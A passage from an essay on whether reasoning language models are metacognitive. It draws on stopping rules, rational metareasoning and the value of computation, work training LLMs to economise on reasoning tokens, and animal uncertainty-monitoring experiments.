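The three stopping rules make different predictions for a system that sets its own depth. Suppose a model checks its confidence every 100 tokens. Under the first rule, it stops when confidence reaches 0.90. The second starts with the same threshold but lowers it by 0.02 at each check. Under the third, the model stops after the first 100 tokens in which confidence doesn't rise. The numbers are invented, and each cell gives the trace's length and final confidence.

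| Problem | Course of confidence | Fixed threshold | Falling threshold | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | From 0.50, up 0.05 per check to 0.95 | 800 tokens, 0.90 | 600 tokens, 0.80 | 1,000 tokens, 0.95 |
| Olympiad problem | From 0.18, up 0.04 per check to 0.94 | 1,800 tokens, 0.90 | 1,200 tokens, 0.66 | 2,000 tokens, 0.94 |
| Problem that stalls | From 0.20, up 0.05 per check to 0.60 | Never stops by itself | 1,500 tokens, 0.60 | 900 tokens, 0.60 |
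| Hopeless problem | 0.10 throughout | Never stops by itself | 4,000 tokens, 0.10 | 100 tokens, 0.10 |

A researcher could therefore measure the model's confidence when it stops and compare it with the length of the trace. A fixed threshold gives the same final confidence at every length, while a falling threshold gives lower confidence after longer traces. A rule based on progress gives no set relation, but it abandons hopeless problems quickly and, like a rule that looks only one block ahead, can stop just before a breakthrough. Since hard questions could lower confidence and lengthen traces even without a falling threshold, the researcher should also compare repeated runs on the same question. All three rules satisfy the functional definition, so this experiment would show which kind of controller the model has only if its confidence causes it to stop.

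### From memory to reasoning

In 2017 Ackerman and Valerie Thompson extended the Nelson–Narens model from memory to reasoning, under the name *meta-reasoning*. In their account, people first judge whether a problem looks solvable, and this affects whether they attempt it. When an answer comes to mind, it comes with a *feeling of rightness*, which affects whether they accept it or think again. Their confidence then changes as they work, and they may continue, switch strategy, ask for help or give up.

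The feeling of rightness has experimental support. In 2011 Thompson and her colleagues asked people to give the first answer that occurred to them and rate how right it felt. They could then take as long as they liked to reconsider. People who felt less sure took longer and changed their answers more often. Answers that came quickly felt more right, but quick answers can be wrong, so people can fail to reconsider a trick question when a wrong answer comes to mind quickly.

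If a reasoning model works this way, how long it reasons should depend on its confidence in its first candidate answer. It should spend few tokens on a trick question it gets wrong. When it answers the same question several times, it should reason longer on the runs where it is less confident in its first candidate. In Ackerman and Thompson's account, the controller also does more than decide when to stop, beginning with a judgment before any work has started. Oh and Gobet argue that many designs omit this judgment and only generate an answer and then check it. They suggest that this omission may help explain a reported accuracy loss of roughly 20% in models that commit early to a poor approach, because such models seldom recover.

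### Metacognition without a concept of mind

The philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that metacognition doesn't require thinking about one's own thoughts. The points above about adults don't settle this, since adults can also think about their own thoughts. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019), Proust calls the basic form of monitoring and control *procedural metacognition*. People, including small children, and (she argues) some other animals can evaluate how well they are remembering or perceiving something without representing that activity as mental.

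A *metarepresentation* is a representation of another representation and its content. To believe "I believe that the capital is Helsinki", someone needs a concept of belief and has to refer to what they believe. Procedural metacognition requires neither. It relies on features of the processing, such as how quickly an answer came, how long the work took and how many alternatives came up. Processes outside awareness turn these cues into a graded feeling of ease or uncertainty, which can guide a person's decision even if they have no words for the feeling.

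Proust's evidence includes cases where one of the two abilities appears without the other. In one experiment, children aged three and a half learned which animal went with which object, and then had to pick the right object from four. Asked how sure they were, they gave the same ratings for pairs they remembered and pairs they didn't. But when they had answered correctly, they looked longer at the smileys that stood for high confidence. In another experiment, infants of 12 and 18 months pointed to the box where they thought a toy was. The experimenters had made the toy unreachable so that they could time how long the infants searched. That time depended on whether the infants had chosen the right box and on the delay before they chose.

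Proust argues that the infants' persistence reflects confidence, because if memory strength drove the search, its length should depend only on the delay. But memories can differ in strength after equal delays, and a strong memory could produce both a correct choice and a long search. The children's results are better evidence than the infants' that a signal can track accuracy even when it can't be reported.

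Proust's account also gives the functionalist an answer to the complaint that a reasoning model has only learned what earns reward. She agrees that reinforcement shapes metacognition, but says some of that reinforcement is internal. A learner compares its present confidence with how similar levels of confidence have turned out before, and adjusts. It learns how likely it is to succeed at a type of task, then how to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. It also learns how sure it should be before acting, given the rewards and penalties. Learning by reinforcement is therefore compatible with monitoring, as long as the learner acquires a signal that predicts its own success. In a model trained to give right answers in few tokens, success and reward nearly coincide, so such a signal is hard to distinguish from a prediction of reward.

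Proust's model of simple decisions can also explain what sets the bounds in the drift-diffusion model. In *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, the philosopher Langland-Hassan describes Proust's model as two linked mechanisms. The first accumulates evidence for each option until the evidence reaches a threshold, and the second adjusts that threshold according to whether past decisions made at it succeeded or failed. A functionalist can call the second mechanism a meta level, even though it is as mechanical as the first.

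### Does every feedback loop qualify?

If any combination of monitoring and control were enough for metacognition, a thermostat would be metacognitive, because it measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. So would much of the brain. Moving an arm, for example, involves predicting the result and correcting for the difference. Langland-Hassan therefore warns that if every process that monitors or calibrates another one counts, "fly-swatting and jump-roping become metacognitive events". The philosopher Peter Carruthers likewise objects that such a broad definition trivializes the notion.

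Proust replies that the controlled activity must itself be cognitive, meaning that its goal is to gain or use information. This excludes the thermostat and most movement. Someone at the edge of a stream, for example, asks "can I jump?" rather than "do I know enough to jump?". She also excludes the automatic merging of sight and sound, because the person doesn't control it. She argues that in metacognition the signal reaches the person as a conscious feeling that they can act on or ignore.

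If that last condition, conscious feeling, is essential, then monitoring plus control is not enough, and we can't tell whether a language model qualifies without first settling whether it is conscious. A functionalist can drop that condition and keep the one about flexibility. The system must then weigh its confidence signal alongside other considerations, so that the same level of confidence leads to different decisions when the stakes or the computation needed for further reasoning change.

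Another reply is that the signal must be about how well the cognitive process is going, such as whether it has succeeded or is getting closer. vLLM's token limit controls reasoning, but the token count doesn't show whether the reasoning is any good. A program that slows an overheating processor also fails this requirement, because temperature doesn't show how well the processing is going.

These replies still count some very simple programs as metacognitive. Newton's method finds where a function equals zero by making a guess, measuring how far off it is, and improving it until the error is small enough. The error measures the adequacy of the guess, and the result is information. The functionalist must either explain why this calculation isn't cognition or accept that a few lines of code can be metacognitive. Accepting this is consistent, but then calling a reasoning model "metacognitive"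 distinguishes it from very little, and it is more useful to ask what the model's signal measures and how flexibly the model responds to it.

Adequacy can also be interpreted differently. The psychologist Josef Perner points out that an animal or child who declines a test may have judged only that the test is difficult. That judgment depends on the subject's own abilities, but so does the judgment that a room is hot, which is not usually counted as metacognition. Langland-Hassan adds that even the mechanism that adjusts the threshold in Proust's model could be tracking how difficult a question can be before answering is no longer worthwhile.

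In his own solution, he accepts that the judgment is about the question but argues that it still matters. People can learn the rule "if the question is very difficult, believe that you do not know the answer", which lets them go from judging a question difficult to knowing that they don't know the answer. Sensitivity to difficulty then contributes to full metacognition, provided that the difficulty becomes apparent in the attempt to answer. Microsoft's router doesn't meet that condition because it rates the difficulty of requests without trying to answer them.

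## The view that metacognitive control is choosing computations by their worth

Decision theory treats thinking as something that uses limited resources, such as time. On this view, a metacognitive controller is a system whose choice of what to compute and when to stop comes close to the best balance between expected gain and resources used. The system can make these choices by any method, so it doesn't need a separate meta level or a feeling of rightness.

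The idea of choosing computations by their worth is older than the psychology of metamemory. In 1968 the statistician I. J. Good proposed using it to control search in chess, and he later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that work out the optimal way to deliberate before they act (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014, *Selecting Computations*). Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory called *rational metareasoning*.

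### The value of one more computation

An agent's belief b makes some action look best. A computation c doesn't change the world, but it may change the belief to b′, and a different action may then look best. The value of the computation is

VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ U(a | b′)] − maxₐ U(a | b) − cost(c)

where U(a | b) is the expected utility of action a under belief b, and E averages over the results that c might have. The agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its belief and repeats. Once no computation has a positive value, it stops and acts. For a reasoning model, the actions are the answers it could give, and a computation is a further stretch of reasoning.

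As an invented example, suppose a model has spent one block of tokens on a question with two possible answers, and now assigns a 60% chance to A being right and 40% to B. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each further block subtracts 0.10. The model could use a second block to check the answer by another method, which points to the right answer 90% of the time. It could use a third block for another independent check that is equally accurate.

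| Situation | Chance of being right if it answers now | Expected chance after one more block | Value of that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first block | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| After a second block that supports A | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| After a second block that supports B | 0.86 | 0.90 | −0.06 |

The second block is clearly worth running, but the third is not, whatever the second one found. If the second check supported A, a third can't change the answer, because even a contradictory result would only bring A back down to 60%. If the second check supported B, a third could change the answer, but it would raise the expected chance of being right by only about 0.04, which is too little to justify the block. Allowing for a fourth block to settle a disagreement would shrink the net loss to about 0.01. The state-based toy controller would still run the third block in this case, because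 it stops at a confidence of 0.90 and has only reached 0.86. Its rule doesn't take into account how much another block would help, which is what determines the value of computation.

The formula also covers the choice of what to think about. Hay and colleagues describe an agent with three options. The first is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the agent already knows what the third is worth. The agent can find out the exact worth of either uncertain option, but doing so subtracts 0.2 from its payoff. If the third option is worth 0, investigating the first raises the expected payoff by 0.25 before that subtraction, while investigating the second adds nothing, because the agent would choose it either way. If the third is worth 1, investigating the second adds 0.375, more than investigating the first. Because the better option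 to investigate depends on what the third is worth, a controller can't give each line of thought a fixed score and always follow the highest.

### Looking only one step ahead

The formula above treats c as the last computation before acting. Russell and Wefald's full definition lets the agent continue optimally afterwards and deducts a penalty for every further computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) includes a task in which this difference can determine when to stop. The agent must predict whether a share price will go up or down, earning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Each round of deliberation produces one piece of evidence for "up" or "down", and at the start the agent considers every underlying frequency of "up" equally likely.

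Suppose the first piece of evidence favours "up". The chance of "up" is now 2/3, so predicting it is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A second piece would agree with probability 2/3, raising the chance to 3/4 and the value of predicting to 1/2. It would disagree with probability 1/3, leaving the agent at even odds and a value of 0. The average is 1/3, the same as the value of predicting now. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore stops, however little effort the second piece would take.

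A better plan is to get a second piece of evidence and, if it produces a tie, a third. After a tie is broken, the chance of being right is 3/5, which is worth 0.2. Before costs, the plan is worth 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.40, and it needs 4/3 pieces on average. It beats stopping whenever a piece costs less than 0.05. Similarly, a check in a reasoning trace can be worthwhile mainly because it shows that another attempt is needed.

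Hay and colleagues proved that a one-step lookahead rule can stop computing too early but never too late, because the optimal policy continues whenever the rule does. The rule stops correctly if it would also stop in every state that further computation could lead to.

They also proved that the average number of computations an optimal agent performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example with answers A and B, perfect information would raise the chance of being right from 0.60 to 1, so at 0.10 per block the best policy uses at most four more blocks on average. A single run can go on much longer. If the evidence keeps cancelling out, the agent keeps returning to its starting belief, where it has as much reason to continue as it did the first time, because the cost of earlier blocks can't be recovered. A very long reasoning trace is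 therefore not by itself a sign of bad control.

### The regress and the learned way out

To calculate the value of a computation exactly, an agent has to consider every result it might have, every computation that might follow each result, and so on until it acts. The number of possible beliefs soon becomes unmanageable. The calculation itself also takes work, and if deciding whether a 0.10 block is worthwhile takes 0.15 worth of work, the agent would do better to guess. It could first ask whether the calculation is worth making, but answering that takes another calculation, and the regress has no natural end.

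One solution is to use a rough estimate that takes almost no computation. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes an Othello program that always took the search step with the highest estimated utility. It evaluated each step as if it were the last, an assumption Russell and Wefald called "untenable in general". The program still soundly beat a standard search that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

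Another way out is to do the expensive work once, in training. Callaway and colleagues started from the fact that the information from a good sequence of computations is usually worth at least as much as the information from a single computation and at most as much as perfect information. Both limits are fairly easy to estimate, so their method mixes them:

estimated VOC = w₁ × (gain from one computation) + w₂ × (gain from perfect information) + w₃ × (gain from perfect information about the relevant part) − w₄ × cost

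The first three weights add up to 1. Training tries different weights and keeps those that earn the most. On the share-price task, the learned policy came within about 5% of the optimum at every cost tested. It beat the one-step rule by about 20% on average wherever the optimal policy looked at more than one piece of evidence. When the cost of evidence was very low, the value of perfect information predicted the true value of computation well. At a cost of 0.1 or more, the gain from a single computation predicted it completely, presumably because longer plans were not worth their cost.

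Even this method uses quantities people chose. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, a network trained by reinforcement learning learned which computations to perform and acquired human-like strategies on a planning task.

Learning stops the regress because the trained system no longer has to calculate the value of anything. Deflationists use the same fact to argue that such a system contains only a stopping rule. On the decision-theoretic view, the calculation can happen in training, in evolution or nowhere at all, as long as the system chooses nearly as well as if it had made the calculation itself.

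### How people choose strategies, plans and effort

Cognitive scientists have used the theory to explain human thinking. The simplest application is to strategies. Choosing between a few complete methods is easier than choosing each step, because the agent only has to predict how each method will turn out:

VOC(strategy, problem) ≈ expected score − γ × expected time

Here γ is what a unit of time is worth. Suppose a careful method is right 90% of the time and takes 60 seconds, while a quick one is right 70% of the time and takes 10. If γ is 0.005 per second, the careful method is worth 0.60 and the quick one 0.65. If γ falls to 0.002, the careful method becomes the better choice, at 0.78 against 0.68. A learner who predicts score and time separately can switch methods as soon as γ changes, whereas one who has stored only an overall rating for each method has to relearn the ratings.

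In 2014, Lieder, Hamrick and colleagues proposed in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection* that people do learn to make both predictions from features of the problem. They taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort sweeps back and forth through the list and swaps neighbours, while merge sort combines short sorted pieces into longer ones. In pilot studies, each comparison took people nearly six times as long in merge sort as in cocktail sort, but on a long list in nearly reverse order, cocktail sort needs so many steps that merge sort is faster. After practising both, participants chose a method for each of 18 new lists, knowing that they would have to sort one of them.

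Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists and for fewer than 30% of the others. Of the 100 participants, 83 chose it more often on lists where it was faster. Three earlier theories of strategy choice had predicted that people would fail to learn which method suited which list. Two of them assume that people store a single number for each strategy, which would have favored cocktail sort because it was faster on most of the practice lists. But people also chose better than Lieder and colleagues' model predicted, so that model is incomplete too. People may have noticed that a list was in reverse order, which the model could not represent, or imagined carrying out each method before choosing.

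The same model worked well as software. It chose between seven sorting algorithms and reached 88% of the highest possible sorting speed, including the time it took to choose. On this task, choosing an algorithm saved more time than it took. None of nine versions of the earlier theories passed 30%.

Lieder and Griffiths developed the theory further in 2017 and addressed, among other problems, how to learn about strategies that look bad. Someone who has succeeded fifty times with one strategy and failed twice with another would never try the second again if they always picked the one with the better record, even though the two failures may have been bad luck. In their model, as Oh and Gobet describe it, the learner randomly draws a plausible value for each strategy from its current beliefs and picks the strategy with the highest value. A strategy with a short record has a wide range of plausible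 values, so the learner sometimes tries it again.

This kind of controller chooses before work starts, using only features of the problem, so, like the question-based toy controller, it would not count as metacognitive on the functional view. On the decision-theoretic view, it counts when those features let it choose about as well as it could with progress reports. There is still some case for calling it metacognitive on the functional view, because it has learned how well its own methods work.

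Planning requires a longer sequence of choices, since each thing a planner works out affects what is worth working out next. Frederick Callaway and others modelled this in 2022. In Oh and Gobet's summary, the planner's state is a tree of possible futures, with only some of the rewards known. Each computation reveals the reward at one more point in the tree and carries a fixed penalty. When the planner stops, it receives the expected value of the plan that looks best, calculated from the rewards it has revealed and the average for those it hasn't. Participants in the experiments had to click on a point to see its reward, which made each step of their planning visible. They adapted their search to the structure of the problem broadly as the model predicted, but they tended to search forwards in time even where another order would have worked equally well.

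*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* also provides evidence from outside the laboratory that people spend longer on a move when further thought is worth more.

The third application is to mental effort. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" printed in green and has to name the colour of the ink, which means overriding the habit of reading. Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2013 that the brain chooses how hard to try by the *expected value of control*:

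EVC(signal, state) = Σ P(outcome | signal, state) × value(outcome) − cost(signal)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the value of an outcome includes what it makes possible later. *Understanding cingulotomy's therapeutic effect in OCD through computer models* explains that the control signal has an identity, which determines which task the brain pursues, such as naming the ink, and an intensity, which determines how strongly the brain pursues it. Suppose weak, medium and strong attention make a person right 70%, 90% and 95% of the time, at costs of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30. If a right answer earns 1, the values are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.65, so medium attention is best. If the person receives the money whatever they answer, more attention earns nothing extra, so weak attention is best.

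Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested that last prediction in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*. People exerted more control when good performance earned more and when the reward depended more on their performance. The theory's claims about the brain are less secure. It assigns a central role to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. But Vriens, Vassena and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*, report that researchers still disagree about whether the region serves control or monitoring.

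According to *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, setting the level of effort is mathematically the same problem as choosing computations. Setting effort resembles a reasoning model setting its own depth, with tokens in place of effort.

### Training a language model on the value of its reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of computation into a reward for a language model's reasoning:

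reward = log P(right answer | question, reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − 0.1 × (number of reasoning tokens)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.80, the gain is log 8, or about 2.1. The gain is close to zero on a question that the model would have got right without the reasoning.

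For each training question, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning. The researchers scored them, kept those that beat the average for that question, and trained the original model to imitate them. They repeated the cycle five times, using the improved model to write the next set. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction. The researchers mainly compared their method with STaR, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own reasoning but selects that reasoning only by whether the answer was right.

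| Model and method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens | Tokens on hard questions | Tokens on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 210 | 170 |
| Llama 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 195 | 128 |
| Llama 3B, De Sabbata and colleagues | 50.1% | 171 | 145 | 72 |
| Llama 8B, examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 | 198 | 151 |
| Llama 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 202 | 130 |
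| Llama 8B, De Sabbata and colleagues | 63.5% | 146 | 139 | 89 |

The method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger, with equal or slightly better accuracy (a rescaled average over the four kinds of question). On a separate set of general-knowledge questions not used in training, it used 36% and 28% fewer tokens. Its accuracy there was 2.5 points higher than STaR's on the smaller model and 3.8 points lower on the larger, though the margins of error overlap.

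A model can save tokens by reasoning less about everything, so De Sabbata and colleagues also compared token use on easy and hard questions, counting a question as easy if the model could answer it without reasoning. With the new reward, the smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with about a third fewer under STaR, so the reward improved how the model distributed its reasoning. The larger model used 36% fewer tokens on easy questions under both methods, so the new reward shortened its reasoning without making it more selective.

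The reward also matches the theory only loosely. An agent estimates the value of a computation before doing it, whereas this reward can be calculated only afterwards, using the right answer, so the model has to learn to predict it from whatever cues it can find. Taken literally, the reward also subtracts 10 for a hundred tokens, almost five times the gain in the example above, so by Russell and Wefald's rule the model should usually answer at once. It doesn't learn to, because training compares each piece of reasoning only with others on the same question and favours the one with the least negative reward.

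Later training methods have mostly penalized reasoning length directly, as described earlier. Oh and Gobet point out that De Sabbata and colleagues improved reasoning the model could already do and added no new metacognitive component.

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models economize on computation even when they aren't rewarded for it. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models a puzzle in which two of up to 16 variables determine an outcome, and the model has to find the pair from a record of trials. It can test one pair after another, or go through the trials and cross off every pair that doesn't fit. With few variables, the models mostly tested pairs. As the number grew, they shifted towards crossing pairs off, which saves more work when there are many variables. They shifted less, and the Qwen models hardly at all, on puzzles where each trial rules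 out few pairs. Hu and colleagues conclude that "resource rationality", meaning the best use of limited computation, emerges from extended reasoning itself.

That conclusion goes beyond the results. The experiment never varied the cost of computation, so it can't show that the models responded to it. Models that simply crossed off pairs whenever a puzzle listed many variables would produce much the same pattern. Puzzle size also predicted the choice of method only weakly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16 for the best statistical model (0 means no predictive value).

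### Good choices without monitoring, and monitoring without good choices

If this view is used to define a metacognitive controller, the definition includes systems that monitor nothing. The deflationist's lookup table chooses optimally when runs on the same type of question don't differ, but it has no information about what the system is doing. So if metacognition requires any monitoring of one's own thinking, choosing computations optimally isn't enough for it.

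The definition also excludes some systems that monitor themselves perfectly. On a hopeless problem, the state-based toy controller never stops by itself, even if its estimate of its chances is exactly right at every check. Yet the value of another block is negative from the start. People do something similar when they keep working in vain on material they have correctly judged to be difficult. It would be odd to say that they have no metacognition, when the problem is that they use it poorly.

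Another difficulty is that almost any behaviour is optimal for some cost of computation. R1's rumination looks wasteful to whoever pays for the tokens, but its developers trained it without a penalty on length, and if tokens are free, repeating earlier reasoning loses nothing as long as the answer doesn't get worse. A researcher who estimates the cost from a system's behaviour, and then finds the behaviour optimal at that cost, has tested very little. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* raises a related problem in research on people, arguing that the evidence for one proposed control mechanism can come from fitting a model of the wrong form to their choices. The view makes predictions only if researchers fix the cost independently of the behaviour, for example by stating a cost per token and then changing it.

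Defenders of the decision-theoretic view can accept all this and give up the definition, but keep rationality as a standard for judging controllers. A clock that loses ten minutes a day is still a clock, though a bad one, and we need to know the right time to say how bad. Similarly, the functional view could determine which systems are metacognitive controllers, and the value of computation could measure how well each one performs. The hopeless problem is then a case of a genuine controller performing badly, and the lookup table is a good policy that involves no metacognition.

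Used in this way, the standard can still provide evidence about monitoring. In the earlier example of a problem with a shortcut, the best fixed allotment earns 0.82, so a system that reliably averages more must be using information about its own run. The question-only limit is harder to establish for real models, because a researcher has to be sure that no cleverer reading of the question would do as well.

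## The view that a system must represent its own mental states

Beating every question-only policy would prove that a reasoning model uses information about its own run, but some philosophers would still deny that the model is metacognitive. For them, metacognition is thinking about thinking. A system that adjusts its reasoning in response to a signal, but never represents that signal as a state of its own mind, has only *executive control*, the ability to direct attention, hold information in mind and resolve conflicts between responses. On this view, the self-representing toy controller is metacognitive but the state-based one isn't.

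### "Above" and "about"

Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, argues that psychologists use "metacognition" for two kinds of process. Executive processes monitor and control other processes without representing them as mental. Metarepresentational processes do represent them as mental, as when someone thinks "I have forgotten her name". In people the two often occur together, because the brain makes whatever is in working memory available to many systems at once, including the one we use to work out what other people think. Someone who recalls a face will therefore usually classify the experience as a memory. But people can use a memory without classifying it as one. For example, people with autism often have severe difficulty representing mental states, yet they can retrieve and use memories successfully.

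Carruthers and Williams (2019) say in *Comparative Metacognition* that a metacognitive process must be *about* another process, not merely *above* it. Their example of a process that is only above another is the part of attention that checks unattended sights and sounds for anything relevant. When you hear your name across a noisy room, this system has monitored the content of a perception (that someone said your name) without representing that you are having one.

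Some who hold this view don't require the system to have a concept of mind. Someone who sees a dark shape in a forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" may be thinking about a bear without representing it as a bear. Similarly, an animal could represent its own uncertainty without having a concept of uncertainty, but it would still have to represent it somehow. The state-based toy controller fails even this weaker standard if its estimate of 0.42 means only "this answer is probably wrong", which is about the answer. It is hard to tell from the number alone whether the estimate is about the answer or the system, and psychologists had the same difficulty with animals.

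### Animals that decline a test

Animals can't tell us what they think, so experiments on them let the subject decline a difficult trial instead of relying on reports. Language models can produce reports about themselves, but they learned how from people's descriptions of their own minds, so the reports don't settle whether a model represents its own mental states.

In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues trained a bottlenosed dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. They then added a third paddle that replaced the trial with an easy one. The dolphin seldom used it after low tones and used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made most of its mistakes.

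The dolphin behaved as if it knew when it was unsure. But Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, points out that such behaviour can have a *private* or a *public* basis. To say whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do. But a friend can judge about as well as you can whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. The dolphin may have relied on the pitch of the tone, which anyone at the pool could hear. Hampton describes three explanations that don't involve access to private states, and a control for each.

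| Explanation | How it produces well-chosen refusals | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cue in the environment | The animal has learned that certain stimuli or conditions seldom lead to reward | New stimuli or a new task |
| Cue in the animal's behaviour | The animal hesitates when it doesn't know, and has learned to decline after hesitating | A choice made before the test appears |
| Competing responses | No answer comes quickly on a hard trial, which leaves time to press the other button | A choice made before or after the test, never alongside it |

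The dolphin experiment had none of these controls. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, controlled for hesitation and competition between responses by making monkeys choose before the test appeared. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose either to take a memory test or to decline it for a guaranteed reward of a food it liked less. On a third of the trials, it had to take the test. The monkeys scored higher on the tests they chose than on the compulsory ones, whereas monkeys that declined at random would have scored the same on both. They also declined more often when Hampton left out the picture, so that there was nothing to remember, which the length of the wait can't explain. Pigeons have not reliably shown the same pattern.

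Tests of transfer also changed opinions. In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys bet on their own answers. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the memory version, in which a monkey saw six pictures, picked out the one that reappeared among nine, and then touched a high- or low-confidence icon. High confidence earned a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while low confidence always earned a small reward. The monkeys chose high confidence more often after right answers than after wrong ones. They had first learned to bet on perceptual judgments, so learning which pictures to avoid could not explain their success on the memory task. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, likewise found that monkeys still declined tests selectively after several changes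 to the test.

### Models that learn from reward alone

The dispute continued because simple learning models also reproduce much of the behaviour. In one of Smith's tasks, a macaque judged whether a box on a screen was sparsely or densely filled with dots. The density varied across 60 levels, and the macaque could press a third button to skip a trial without reward or penalty. It did so mostly near the middle of the range. In related experiments, the monkeys received feedback only after a whole block of trials, and in a rearranged order, so they could hardly connect a result with the choice that earned it. They still declined the hardest trials. Le Pelley (2012) replied in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* that simple reinforcement learning can explain this pattern too.

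It is easy to see why such models do well. In a simplified version, past rewards give the better answer to a box d levels from the middle of the scale a strength of

strength = 1 − ½ × e^(−kd)

and the animal declines whenever the strength is below a threshold θ. With k at 0.2 and θ at 0.75 (invented values), it declines within about 3.5 levels of the middle, so roughly from level 27 to level 34. A metacognitive model of the same animal would have it set two limits of confidence, at 27 and 34, and decline whenever its impression fell between them. The predictions are identical. When both kinds of model are run on a real macaque's choices over about 3,000 trials, each comes within two percentage points on average, and each can imitate the other almost perfectly. A good fit is therefore no evidence for either account.

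In a 2013 experiment, Smith and colleagues gave macaques a second task to perform while they classified pictures as sparse or dense, or responded "uncertain". The second task disrupted the uncertain responses far more than the sparse and dense ones. A model that treats all three as learned reactions to the picture cannot explain this difference. Hampton (2019) concluded that some of what monkeys do in these tests appears to depend on introspection, although he had earlier argued that public cues could explain many of the demonstrations.

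### The gatekeeper

Carruthers agrees that learned reactions don't explain the data, but objects that flexible, intelligent decisions can still be entirely about the world. He once proposed that some animals have a gatekeeping mechanism that detects when two plans are nearly equal in strength, holds both back and prompts the animal to look for more information. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is Prior*, replied that this mechanism is metacognition, because it assesses whether the output of first-order thinking is good enough to act on and changes the animal's strategy if it isn't.

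Carruthers's critics are clearly right by the functional definition. Carruthers can reply that a device can compare the strength of two plans without representing them as plans, just as a balance compares two weights without representing them as weights. The two sides then agree on the mechanism but disagree about whether to call it metacognitive.

Carruthers's later account is harder to accommodate. On this account, a monkey facing a difficult picture imagines pressing "dense", expects the press to fail, and feels bad about it, so moving on seems better. The monkey is appraising a risk, not its own mind. Imagining an action takes working memory, so a second task should interfere with it, as it did. The result that counted against the learning models is therefore consistent with this account.

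He explains Hampton's memory test in the same way. The monkey can follow the rule "take the test only if X was on the screen", where X is whatever its memory supplies. If no X comes to mind, it declines. The monkey needs a memory to do this, but it doesn't need to know that it has one. Hampton had considered this possibility among others, including an internal flag that marks a memory as present without giving its content. Such a flag would be much harder to describe as a thought about the screen, but the monkey's early choice doesn't show whether it used the rule or a flag.

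Carruthers and Williams treat information-seeking similarly. Monkeys that haven't seen where food is hidden will look before they choose, but they need not realize that they don't know. They could be in a state whose content is simply the question "where is the food?" and search until they find the answer. Reasoning traces are ambiguous in the same way. A model that writes "Wait, is 391 divisible by 17?" has raised a question about a number, even though "wait" makes the question sound like a doubt about the model itself.

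### Two results from the dispute

Results from capuchin monkeys at first seemed to be a problem for Carruthers. Couchman and colleagues reported that capuchins easily learned a "middle" response to middling pictures but almost never used the uncertain response to decline a trial, even though their rewards gave them reason to. If declining is only a first-order reaction, capuchins should have been able to do it.

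Carruthers and a colleague suggested that capuchins simply care less about risk. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c in lost time, and declining earns 0. Taking a test with a chance p of success is then worthwhile whenever

p > c / (1 + c)

With two possible answers, a guess is right half the time, so declining is better than guessing only if the penalty for a wrong answer, c, is more than 1. With six answers, a guess is right one time in six, and declining can be better once c exceeds 0.2. In 2016 Michael Beran and colleagues gave capuchins a task with six options, and they began to decline hard trials. The change in behaviour came from the rewards and penalties, so the earlier failure was poor evidence about what capuchins can monitor. A language model that never declines a question may likewise just have learned that guessing carries no penalty, so researchers who give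 opt-out tests to models have to set the penalty high enough to make declining worthwhile.

Carruthers predicted that poor metarepresentation would impair people's judgments about their own uncertainty but not their ability to decline hard trials. Toby Nicholson and colleagues, including Carruthers and Williams, tested this in 2019 with autistic and non-autistic adults. In one task, modelled on the monkey experiments, participants could decline trials. In the other, they reported how confident they were. The autistic group did as well as the non-autistic group at declining trials but worse at judging their confidence. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups, and skill at inferring other people's mental states predicted only the confidence judgments.

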